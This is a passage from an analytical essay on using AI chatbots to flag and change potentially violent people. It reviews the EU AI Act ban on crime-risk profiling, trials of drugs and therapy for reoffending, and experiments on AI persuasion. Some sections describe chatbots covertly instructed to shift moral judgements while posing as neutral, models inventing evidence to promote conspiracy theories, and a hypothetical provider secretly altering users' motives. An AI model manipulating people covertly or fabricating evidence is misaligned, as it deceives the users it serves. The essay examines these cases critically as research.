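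eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* covers an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which eight of ten chatbots failed to consistently stop simulated teenagers from planning attacks across 18 scenarios. The investigation tested whether chatbots refuse to help, which they could do every time without recognising which users are dangerous. Because all the simulated users were attackers, it also can't show how often a detector would flag harmless people. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, announce a benchmark that is still in development and also evaluates chatbots rather than users.

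Inferring a lasting disposition from what someone writes may be harder than spotting a plan. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.29 with self-reports, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation. Those models are long out of date, and months of private conversation reveal more than Facebook posts do. Still, a provider that wants to change a user's readiness for violence should first show that it can measure that readiness.

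### What Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union has banned one way of selecting people. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, in the text given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour, interests or finances. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a police system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

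The word "solely" leaves a lot permitted. The ban doesn't apply when AI supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The Commission's examples include a system that helps officials decide on early release, if they base the decision on the prisoner's past offences and behaviour since. A parole board could therefore use AI to help choose candidates for the programme in the parole case. The system would count as high-risk, which brings duties such as oversight by trained people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that systems used exclusively for national security are outside the Act.

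OxRec shows how narrow the ban is. The inspectorate classes it as high-risk rather than prohibited because probation staff don't base their final assessment on profiling alone, although it says OxRec looks at first like a prohibited system. The inspectorate doesn't regard STATIC-99R as AI, since people devised its scoring rules, so the Act doesn't cover it.

It is less clear how the ban applies to the flagged-user case. The Commission says that companies may generally profile customers for their own business and safety, as long as they aren't acting for the police or under a legal duty to predict crime. But it is referring to companies for which the risk of crime is "purely accidental and secondary", which doesn't describe a provider using a classifier built to find future attackers. The provider could answer that it relies on what the man wrote and not on a profile. This would be convincing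 if he had discussed buying a gun, which is close to one of the Commission's examples of a verifiable fact. Questions about a car park would support that answer less well. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) makes clear that the guidelines are non-binding, so a court could draw the line elsewhere.

### Whether a mild intervention excuses more mistakes

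A defender of chatbot programmes can reply that false positives matter less when the intervention is mild. People put up with smoke alarms that mostly go off over burnt toast because the noise is a small nuisance compared with the damage a fire can do. Similarly, a harmless user who sees a helpline number can ignore it, but a harmless man who has had an injection to lower his sexual drive has to live with the effects.

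This seems right for open offers. Showing a phone number to 224 people would be a very small burden if it prevented an attack. But a phone number probably won't halve anyone's risk. If it lowers the risk by 1%, the provider has to show it to about 11,000 flagged people for each attack prevented. That may still be worth doing, but a provider can't defend a programme by claiming it is as mild as a helpline and as effective as something much stronger. And if an offer is that mild, the provider could show it to every user without using a detector.

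The selection may also be harsher than the intervention. Before the chatbot changes its tone, staff may have read the private conversations of 1,000 harmless people, and a flag can later lead to a report to the police. The Commission considers a police tool that scores children partly by the risk levels of their siblings and friends. The police register and monitor the children it picks out and refer them to youth "care" services. The Commission thinks the system is likely to be illegal, because the ban depends on how the police choose the children, not on how gently they treat them. In a far more extreme case, the authorities in Xinjiang used algorithms to help select people for detention.

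People also cannot always refuse a mild intervention. Horiuchi notes that a right to refuse is worth little if refusing brings a substantial disadvantage. Horiuchi would make the duties on such systems stricter as they become more covert, coercive or consequential, and would presumptively prohibit certain combinations of covert inference and manipulation. The secret programme in the flagged-user case looks like one of these combinations.

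Secrecy also makes the mistakes almost impossible to see. Of the 1,009 flagged users, 1,000 would stay peaceful without the programme and about 1,004 with it. The provider would see a success rate above 99% either way, and the harmless users wouldn't know they had anything to complain about.

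## What drugs and therapy have done to reoffending

The calculations for the chatbot provider were based on the optimistic assumption that a programme would halve the risk of an attack. For decades researchers have tested drugs and therapies on people who have harmed others or fear they will. The best trials have mostly found smaller effects or none, and one large prison programme may have made its participants more dangerous.

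### Drugs that lower sexual drive

Anti-libidinal drugs lower sexual drive, often by lowering testosterone. Their use on offenders is commonly called chemical castration, and some jurisdictions impose it by law. A brain hormone called GnRH stimulates the pituitary gland, which then stimulates the testicles to produce testosterone. GnRH agonists mimic this hormone so persistently that the pituitary stops responding. Testosterone rises before it falls, which may temporarily increase aggression and desire, so doctors have to add a second drug at the start. GnRH antagonists block the hormone instead, and lower testosterone to the level of a castrated man within about three days.

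Testosterone also protects bones. *Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders*, a review of drugs for people with sexual interests such as paedophilia, describes osteoporosis, a loss of bone strength, as a common side effect of the agonist leuprolide. Several of the leuprolide findings it reports are each based on a single patient.

*Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020) reports a better test, carried out in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned 52 men with paedophilic disorder to one dose of degarelix, an antagonist developed for prostate cancer, or to a placebo. All the men had sought help themselves, and few reported a past conviction for a contact offence. The main outcome was a risk score from 0 to 15 that combined paedophilic disorder, sexual preoccupation, poor self-regulation,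 low empathy and the man's own estimate of his risk of offending.

After two weeks, the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 with degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 with the placebo, so the reduction was 1.8 points larger with degarelix. The researchers had decided beforehand that a reduction of 5 points would be clinically significant, and only a subgroup of six high-risk men, three in each arm, reached that threshold.

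The main weakness is that nobody counted offences, and nobody has yet checked the score against actual abuse. The score is also slightly circular, because a man gets zero for sexual preoccupation if his desire is very low, and the drug lowers desire. Only the two sexual components improved significantly more than with the placebo, while empathy and self-regulation hardly differed between the groups. Many men could probably guess which injection they had received, since 22 of 25 in the degarelix group had a reaction at the injection site, compared with 1 of 26 in the placebo group.

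Liver enzymes rose in 11 men on degarelix and 2 on the placebo. Two men on degarelix went into hospital with increased suicidal thoughts, and one of them had reported such thoughts before the injection. Even so, when the researchers asked the men on degarelix at ten weeks whether they would like another dose, 15 said yes and 9 said no. The drug seems to offer relief to men who are frightened of their own desires, but it is still unknown whether it protects any children.

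### Why volunteers make a treatment look good

Comparing men who accept a treatment with men who refuse it or drop out is much easier, but it can make the treatment look more effective than it is. Men who keep appointments for a year tend to differ from men who don't, and those differences may keep them out of trouble. An Australian trial shows how large this error can be.

Sertraline is a common antidepressant that acts on serotonin, a brain chemical linked to impulsive aggression. *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) tested the drug on men in New South Wales who scored high for impulsiveness and had at least two convictions for violence. Everyone took sertraline for four weeks. The team then randomly assigned the 630 men still taking part to a year of sertraline or a placebo, and neither the men nor the staff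 knew who was taking which. The team looked up the men's convictions in a state database.

Within a year, 22.6% of the men on sertraline and 22.5% of those on the placebo had committed a violent offence that led to a conviction. Among 164 men who had started the first four weeks but left before the random assignment, the figure was 32.9%. If the researchers had compared only the men on sertraline with the men who left, the drug would have appeared to cut violence by about 31%, but the same comparison would have made the placebo look just as effective. Adjusting for jobs, juvenile detention and previous offences shrank the gap only to 27% for sertraline and 25% for the placebo. The tablets can't explain any of the gap, but some of it may be a real benefit of the support that nurses and psychologists gave everyone in the trial.

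Comparing the men's scores before and after treatment would have been just as misleading. Among the fewer than half who filled in the questionnaire at 22 weeks, impulsiveness fell by about 18 points on sertraline and 19 on the placebo. An earlier small pilot reported lower impulsiveness and anger after three months as a promising result, but it had no placebo group, so the treatment may not have caused the change. The same doubt applies to Champion's figures for the Aldous chatbot.

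The trial's main weakness is that most men stopped taking the tablets. Only 58% were taking them regularly after ten weeks and about a quarter after a year, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering sertraline than of taking it. The results are also compatible with anything from a quarter less violence to a third more.

Butler and colleagues highlight that after two years, 28.2% of the sertraline group had committed a domestic violence offence, compared with 35.7% of the placebo group. This difference would matter a great deal if it held up. But they had not planned the two-year analysis in advance, the planned one-year difference was not statistically significant, and violent offending overall was no lower on sertraline after two years. The result is a good reason to run another trial, but it is too weak to justify prescribing the drug to violent men.

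### The same people on and off medication

Sweden's national registers of prescriptions and convictions let researchers compare each person's months on a drug with their months off it, which holds upbringing, genes and other stable traits constant. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues made this comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 for more than 25,000 people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and found that men's rate of crime was 32% lower while they were taking ADHD medication. In *JAMA* in 2016, Zheng Chang and colleagues followed some 22,000 released prisoners and found that violent reoffending was 42% lower during periods on antipsychotics, 38% lower on stimulants and 52% lower on drugs for addiction. Antidepressants showed no such association, which fits the sertraline result.

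These are the largest drug effects in this literature, and they are effects on offending itself. But people often stop taking medication when something else goes wrong, such as a relapse into drinking or the loss of a home. That event may cause both the missed prescription and the crime, and the comparison can't separate its effect from the drug's. The drugs also treated disorders for which the patients had reason to want help. The results therefore support proper psychiatric care for offenders who are ill, but provide little evidence on medicating people only because they are dangerous.

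### Eight weeks of therapy in Liberia

The most encouraging trial of therapy took place in Monrovia, Liberia, among 999 men recruited because they were involved in crime. A public draw decided who would get eight weeks of group sessions based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The facilitators, mostly former fighters or criminals, taught the men to manage anger, plan ahead and see themselves as ordinary members of society. A second draw gave some men 200 dollars, so each man received therapy, cash, both or neither.

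A decade later, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues interviewed 833 of the men, 93% of those known to be alive, for *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (2023). They combined seven outcomes, including theft, fighting, drug selling and carrying a weapon, into one index. The table gives the difference from the group that received nothing, in standard deviations. A fall of 0.2 would move an average man from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile for antisocial behaviour.

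| | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

After ten years, the men in both therapy groups reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the untreated men. Almost all of the 30 scholars who made forecasts had expected therapy alone to have no effect by then, and the research team had expected much the same.

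The result for therapy alone is less certain than the result for therapy with cash. The effect faded within a year and then came back, and a difference as large as the one at ten years would arise by chance about 6% of the time if therapy did nothing. The benefit was large among the quarter of men who had been most antisocial at the start and close to zero among the rest. Abuse of partners didn't clearly change in any group.

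The main weakness is that the men reported all the outcomes themselves. Liberia has no usable crime records, and men who had spent eight weeks hearing that crime was wrong might have been more willing to hide their own crimes. To check, Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know 240 of the men after the one-year survey and asked again about theft, drugs, gambling and homelessness. They found no sign that treated men were hiding more than the others, but nobody repeated this check at ten years.

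### England's prison programme for sex offenders

England and Wales accredited a group programme for imprisoned sex offenders in 1992. Groups of eight men met for about 180 hours in all. They gave accounts of their offences that had to match what their victims had said, challenged the beliefs behind the offences and did exercises to increase empathy for victims.

Mews, Di Bella and Purver (2017), in *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme*, compared 2,562 men who had started the programme with 13,219 who had not, matched on 87 recorded characteristics. Over an average of 8.2 years after release, 10.0% of the treated men and 8.0% of the matched men committed another sexual offence. If the programme caused this difference, it produced one extra reoffender for every 50 men treated. For offences involving images of children, the rates were 4.4% for the treated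 men and 2.9% for the matched men.

The evaluation's main weakness is that the prisons did not assign treatment places at random. Records contained little information about deviant sexual interests, which predict reoffending and may have led staff to pick the more dangerous men. Mews and colleagues calculated that the apparent harm would no longer be statistically significant if such a hidden factor raised both the odds of treatment and the odds of reoffending by 48%. It would have to raise both by 122% for the results to be compatible with a true benefit of two percentage points. It is therefore uncertain whether treatment increased reoffending, but it seems unlikely to have reduced it by a worthwhile amount.

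Mews and colleagues suggest that hearing other men's stories may have made offending seem normal, and that some men may have swapped contacts. Neither could happen to the prisoner in the parole case, who talks alone with a chatbot. But the English programme also spent much of its time reviewing offences and encouraging empathy for victims, and later research cast doubt on whether either reduces risk. The chatbot also takes the prisoner through his three attacks, so its designers should be able to explain why they expect that to help.

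The results also depend on how long the men were followed. Two years after release the treated men were only 0.2 percentage points worse, but the gap grew to 2.1 points among men followed for seven years. An earlier evaluation, which stopped at two years, found almost identical rates of sexual reconviction and, among the treated men, fewer reconvictions for sexual and violent offences combined.

The prison service stopped the programme in February 2017 and replaced it with Horizon and Kaizen, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (2017). One man quoted in the Institute of Criminology's *SOTP* had waited three years for a place and another four for the extended version, then heard on television that "it's made me worse".

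Lösel, Link and Carl (2026), in *Social‐Therapeutic Custodial Treatment of Individuals Who Committed Sexual Offences*, followed 1,245 men released from Bavarian prisons, many of whom had spent about two years in special units offering therapy, work, training and gradual preparation for release. Over nine years, 6.0% of the treated men and 8.0% of the untreated men committed another sexual offence. This gap is as large as the English one but in the opposite direction, and with so few men it could easily be chance. Reoffending of any kind was significantly lower among the treated men, at 35.9% compared with 41.4%. Like the English study, this one relied on statistical matching, so hidden differences between the groups could also explain its results.

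### What happens to the effects in larger trials

Random assignment removes that doubt. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 randomised trials with 9,443 participants. It reports odds ratios, which are the odds of reoffending with the programme divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 means lower odds with the programme. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean for a group in which 40% would otherwise reoffend.

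| Trials | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Reoffending, if 40% without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 0.72 | 0.56–0.92 | 32% |
| At least 50 people treated | 0.87 | 0.68–1.11 | 37% |
| At least 100 people treated | 0.90 | 0.71–1.14 | 38% |
| Cognitive behavioural programmes, larger trials | 1.00 | 0.69–1.44 | 40% |
| Therapeutic communities, larger trials | 0.64 | 0.46–0.91 | 30% |

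More than half of the apparent benefit disappears when the small trials are excluded. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if the measured effect is large, and small trials that find no effect are less likely to be published. Beaudry and colleagues found signs of this publication bias. Enthusiastic founders may also run a small programme better than a prison system can run a large one, in which case some of the lost benefit was real but hard to reproduce.

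One of the six larger cognitive behavioural trials resembles an AI programme more closely than any other study reviewed here. Chaple and colleagues gave prisoners in ten American prisons 48 interactive multimedia modules to work through individually over 12 weeks. They found no significant reduction in returns to prison within a year. A chatbot that can respond to what prisoners say may do better than a set of modules, but that still has to be shown.

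Therapeutic communities, in which prisoners live together in a separate unit and help run it, did best. That result rests on only two trials, both of programmes that also offered help after release. *Drug use among people in prison*, a review of prison drug treatment, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of cohort studies that also found fewer rearrests after such communities. Medication alone would not provide the communal living and outside support that may explain these results.

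None of the 29 trials described its programme as compulsory, and the record for compulsory treatment is worse. *The Effectiveness of Germany's Compulsory Forensic Addiction Treatment* summarises a review that found only nine acceptable studies of such treatment. Two showed some benefit, two showed more reoffending, and the others showed no clear effect.

### A quieter drive or a changed motive

Ten weeks after the injection in the Swedish trial, 15 of the 26 men in the degarelix group said they had no sexual attraction to minors, compared with 3 of the 26 in the placebo group. The drug appears to have changed what they wanted, but their testosterone was still at castration level, so the trial doesn't show what they wanted once it recovered. Suppressing testosterone gives a man no new reason to avoid children and no practice in resisting an urge, so if the urge returns with the hormone, he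 will be little better able to resist it than before.

Evidence from other drugs suggests that effects on desire do wear off after treatment stops. *The Off-Label Use of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Sexual Behavior Management* describes a small trial in which men's sexual function improved when they took breaks from antidepressants of sertraline's type. Doctors who use such a drug to dampen an offender's desire should expect it to return when he stops. The Swedish register studies fit this pattern, with more offending in the months without medication. Approving a drug therefore means approving years of continued treatment, which may damage bones.

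The effects of therapy can last after the sessions end, as they seem to have done in Monrovia, but they don't always. Blattman and colleagues write that a school programme for nearly 5,000 teenagers in Chicago cut arrests by about half while it ran, but that most of the effect disappeared soon afterwards.

Even in Monrovia, the men's values may not have changed. After ten years, those who had received both therapy and cash were more patient and had better mental health, but neither therapy group differed clearly from the untreated men on a measure of identity and values. Blattman and colleagues warn that such things are hard to measure. Still, the men seem to have become better at acting on the wishes they already had. The parole programme is more ambitious because it tries to make the prisoner care less about being feared, and this trial found the least evidence for that kind of change.

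Some offenders benefit little from any of these methods. Lowering sexual drive removes the motive only if the motive was desire, so a man who rapes out of anger or a wish for power still has that motive after the injection. Landgren and colleagues note that only about half of the men prosecuted for sexually abusing children have paedophilic disorder, and that poor self-regulation and low empathy create risks the drug doesn't address. In Bavaria, men who had raped adults went on to commit more violent offences and fewer sexual ones than men who had abused children. The prisoner in the parole case is much closer to the men in the sertraline trial, who were no less violent on the drug.

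### What to expect of a new method

A 2018 overview by de Waard, also described in the German addiction study, drew on 219 meta-analyses of criminal justice programmes. On average, the programmes seemed to prevent about one in eight cases of reoffending. That is a reasonable starting guess, but it may be too high because many of the underlying studies were weak.

If we use this figure instead of the assumed half, the programme for 1,000 convicted people, 100 of whom would reoffend, prevents 12 or 13 offences, or one for every 80 people treated. The chatbot provider with 1,009 flagged users prevents about one attack, at a rate of one for every 900 or so people whose motives it alters.

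At that level, the programme would cause about as many attacks as it prevented if it pushed just one of the provider's 1,000 harmless flagged users into violence, perhaps because he discovered that the chatbot had been trying to change him. The English programme, if it did cause the difference, raised sexual reoffending by a quarter among men who had agreed to take part.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of one eighth at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 17,000 people in the convicted group and about 210,000 in the flagged group, with half of each left untreated. They would also have to wait for results. England's prisons ran their programme for almost 25 years before an evaluation led them to stop.

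## What conversations with AI do to beliefs, values and conduct

Experiments with chatbots have already included more than 17,000 people, a size that would be very hard to reach in prison trials. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 people in Britain, most of whom talked to a chatbot trying to change their political opinions. Such experiments usually measure opinions a few minutes after the conversation. Fewer have measured moral judgements or feelings about other groups, and fewer still have measured what people did afterwards.

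The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, summarizes the experiments as showing that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. It discusses influence and manipulation under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The provider in the flagged-user case would use the same ability for a better purpose.

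### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A false belief can be enough to make someone dangerous. According to *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026), the theory that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in 2020. Talking people out of such beliefs might therefore prevent some attacks.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes trying to refute that evidence, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Belief, rated from 0 to 100, fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Two months after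 the first experiment, the researchers asked again and found no sign that the effect had faded.

This is close to persuasion by reasons alone. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled chatbot claims as true, and in the few cases where a participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, belief did not fall significantly. But only about 27% of those who talked to the chatbot about their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. The rest still leaned towards the theory or were undecided.

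In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They posted a correction that September in *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The correction reduces the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but still shows a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The exact figures above may change slightly, but the finding looks solid. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

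Later studies extend this finding to beliefs more closely related to political violence. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Talking to a chatbot reduced their confidence in those claims more than being told the claims were wrong. Whether the chatbot tailored its arguments to their values or only to the information they had cited made no significant difference. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with eight versions of such a conversation, in which the effect persisted through most of the changes.

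The people in these studies were mostly paid survey-takers, and someone planning an attack is likely to be more committed than them. In the 2024 study, belief fell by only about 6 points among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. But the warehouse worker in the flagged-user case already talks to a chatbot every night, which is partly why the secret programme is tempting.

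### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation lasting nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o changed their opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later, so changes in political opinions seem to fade more than changes in beliefs about conspiracies.

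The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the models, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The table gives the main results in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Selecting the replies predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
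| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Mixed |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 | – |

The most persuasive models tended to make the most factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing. The most persuasive combinations moved people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points, and about 30% of the claims they made were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

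Some prompts told the model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a technique in which a canvasser invites people to reflect on their own experiences. Both approaches did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. This suggests that the chatbots were better at supplying information than at changing what people cared about, which matters for a provider that wants to change motives. Facts might help the warehouse worker if he is wrong about who dismissed him, but they would do less for the prisoner in the parole case, who already knows what the stranger said to him.

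The small effect of personal information is only partly reassuring, because the models were given people's initial opinions and sometimes details such as age and gender, while the warehouse worker's chatbot has eleven weeks of what he has told it in confidence. All the models also date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

### An experiment on moral judgements in Hong Kong

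Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to shift people's moral judgements without telling them. They showed 53 young adults eight short descriptions of minor wrongdoing, such as a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler or a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For each act, participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts a third time.

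In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act while following secret instructions. It tried to make people more lenient if they had given a rating above 5 and stricter if they had given one below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The researchers told it to present itself as neutral, ask questions and never reveal its aim. It could encourage leniency, for example, by bringing up the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure they were under. In the other four conversations, a control chatbot talked about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

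The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions on different acts.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immorality** | | | |
| Pushed to be stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed to be more lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| **Punishment** | | | |
| Pushed to be stricter | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
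| Pushed to be more lenient | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
| Talked about something else | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

The changes in immorality ratings were statistically significant in both directions, immediately and after two weeks. Among all 47 people who returned, the push towards leniency lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately and to 6.81 after two weeks. Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not significant. Punishment ratings changed less consistently, and the only significant change in them in the table was the rise after two weeks among people pushed to be stricter.

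When a chatbot always pushes people towards the middle of the scale, some of the movement it appears to cause is regression to the mean. Someone who gives an act an 8 in a bad mood will probably rate it lower next time, whether or not anyone has talked to them, and someone who gives it a 2 will probably rate it higher. The control rows in the table can't show this effect because they combine high and low first ratings, whose movements cancel out.

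Teng and colleagues therefore split the control acts into high and low halves by first rating. Neither half's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot targeted did, so the immediate effect looks real. The lasting effect is less certain. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the high control acts fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it means the gap between the two groups shrank. They did not compare the first and last ratings of these matched groups, which would have shown how much of the gap remained.

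Talking about cats is also a weak comparison for talking about morality. Any five-minute discussion of the manager and his relative might have moderated people's first reaction, even if the chatbot wasn't trying to change their views. The researchers could have dealt with both problems by randomly choosing whether to push people's ratings of each act up or down, then comparing the two groups from the same starting point.

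Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That doesn't follow, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. It would have been better to ask participants directly what they thought the chatbot was doing.

It is also doubtful that anyone's values changed. Someone who judges the manager less harshly after thinking about the pressure he was under may care about fairness as much as before. To find out, the researchers could have tested whether people also became more lenient about acts they had not discussed. None of the eight acts involved serious violence, and the researchers chose them because people in a pilot study judged them only moderately wrong. It would presumably be harder to change the mind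 of a man who has believed since childhood that it is right to punch someone for an insult.

### Feelings about other groups

An extremist's motives are more like hatred of a group than disapproval of a manager. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested 1,224 people. The conversations weakened belief in the conspiracy theories and led people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews to see them more favourably. Correcting a belief may therefore sometimes improve how people feel about a group.

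In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the party they opposed. In one experiment, Democrats who talked to a "Republican" chatbot for ten minutes rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. When the researchers repeated the experiment, most of the effect had gone a week later.

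They also had participants choose whether to spend three minutes talking to an actual supporter of the other party or thinking about their own death. After a conversation with the chatbot about immigration, 67% chose to talk to the opponent, compared with 61% in the control group. This change in conduct is small, but participants had to do what they chose. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment that also measured anti-democratic attitudes, which are closer to political violence, but it used a questionnaire.

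### The reThink chatbot

Some chatbots already address people who may be about to commit a crime. From March 2022, people in the United Kingdom who searched the pornography site Pornhub for terms suggesting an interest in child sexual abuse images saw a warning and a chatbot called reThink. The chatbot offered to put them in touch with Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. Its replies were scripted, and about 80% of users pressed buttons instead of typing.

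*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Tasmania, examined the results up to August 2023. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times. This led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and about 68 calls or chats with the helpline, or one for every 41,000 displays. Many people saw the chatbot more than once, so the share of people who made contact must have been higher, by an unknown amount.

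Searches for abuse images on the site fell significantly during the project, and most sessions that triggered the warning once appear to have included no further searches of this kind. The chatbot may have contributed little to this. The warning had already been running for a year when the chatbot was added, and the evaluators had no data from before the warning. In mid-2023 the project changed the wording twice and switched the chatbot off for four weeks, but these changes were too close together for the evaluators to separate their effects. Some users may also have gone to other sites, which the evaluators could not observe.

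Even if the whole fall in searches were real, it would not show that anyone's sexual interests had changed. The warning deters people, and the chatbot refers them to humans who might help them change. If the 1,009 flagged users from the earlier example responded at the same rate as Pornhub's visitors, fewer than one would ask for information. They would probably respond more often, since they would already be talking to a chatbot. A more flexible chatbot might also do better than a scripted one. Scanlan and colleagues found that some typed conversations went badly, and *reThink Chatbot*, a presentation of the results, recommends a chatbot that can handle a broader range of replies.

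The evidence closest to the parole case is still the trial of multimedia modules in American prisons and the company's own figures for the Aldous chatbot. Neither would justify telling a parole board that an AI programme makes prisoners safer to release.

### Whether any of this reduces violence

None of these studies counted violent acts, so none shows that conversation with AI reduces violence. The 2024 conspiracy study asked people whether they intended to join protests in support of their theory, which is very different from committing violence. Those intentions were low to begin with and fell slightly, but not significantly.

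The sertraline trial showed that people's scores can improve without the treatment making them safer, and the Liberian trial showed that reported crime can fall without a clear change in values. These results weaken one possible defence of AI programmes, which is that changing beliefs and feelings should reduce violence because they cause conduct. That defence is still plausible for someone whose only motive is a false belief.

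The missing trial is feasible. In the sertraline trial, about 22.5% of the men on the placebo committed a violent offence within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-eighth reduction in that rate among similar men, researchers would need about 6,600 of them, half of whom would not get the chatbot. That is far fewer than the 210,000 flagged users a provider would need. The trial would be large for a prison service, but a chatbot can talk to 3,300 men much more cheaply than therapists can.

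### Why the same ability serves any operator's ends

In the Hong Kong experiment, the same chatbot made people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. A rule set the direction solely by whether a rating was above or below 5. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found the same two-way effect on factual beliefs. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had nearly the same effects. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

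In a later experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead and lowered belief by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions, but most had not.

Two other safeguards worked fairly well. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by less than 5 points but still lowered it about as effectively. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less afterwards than they had at the start.

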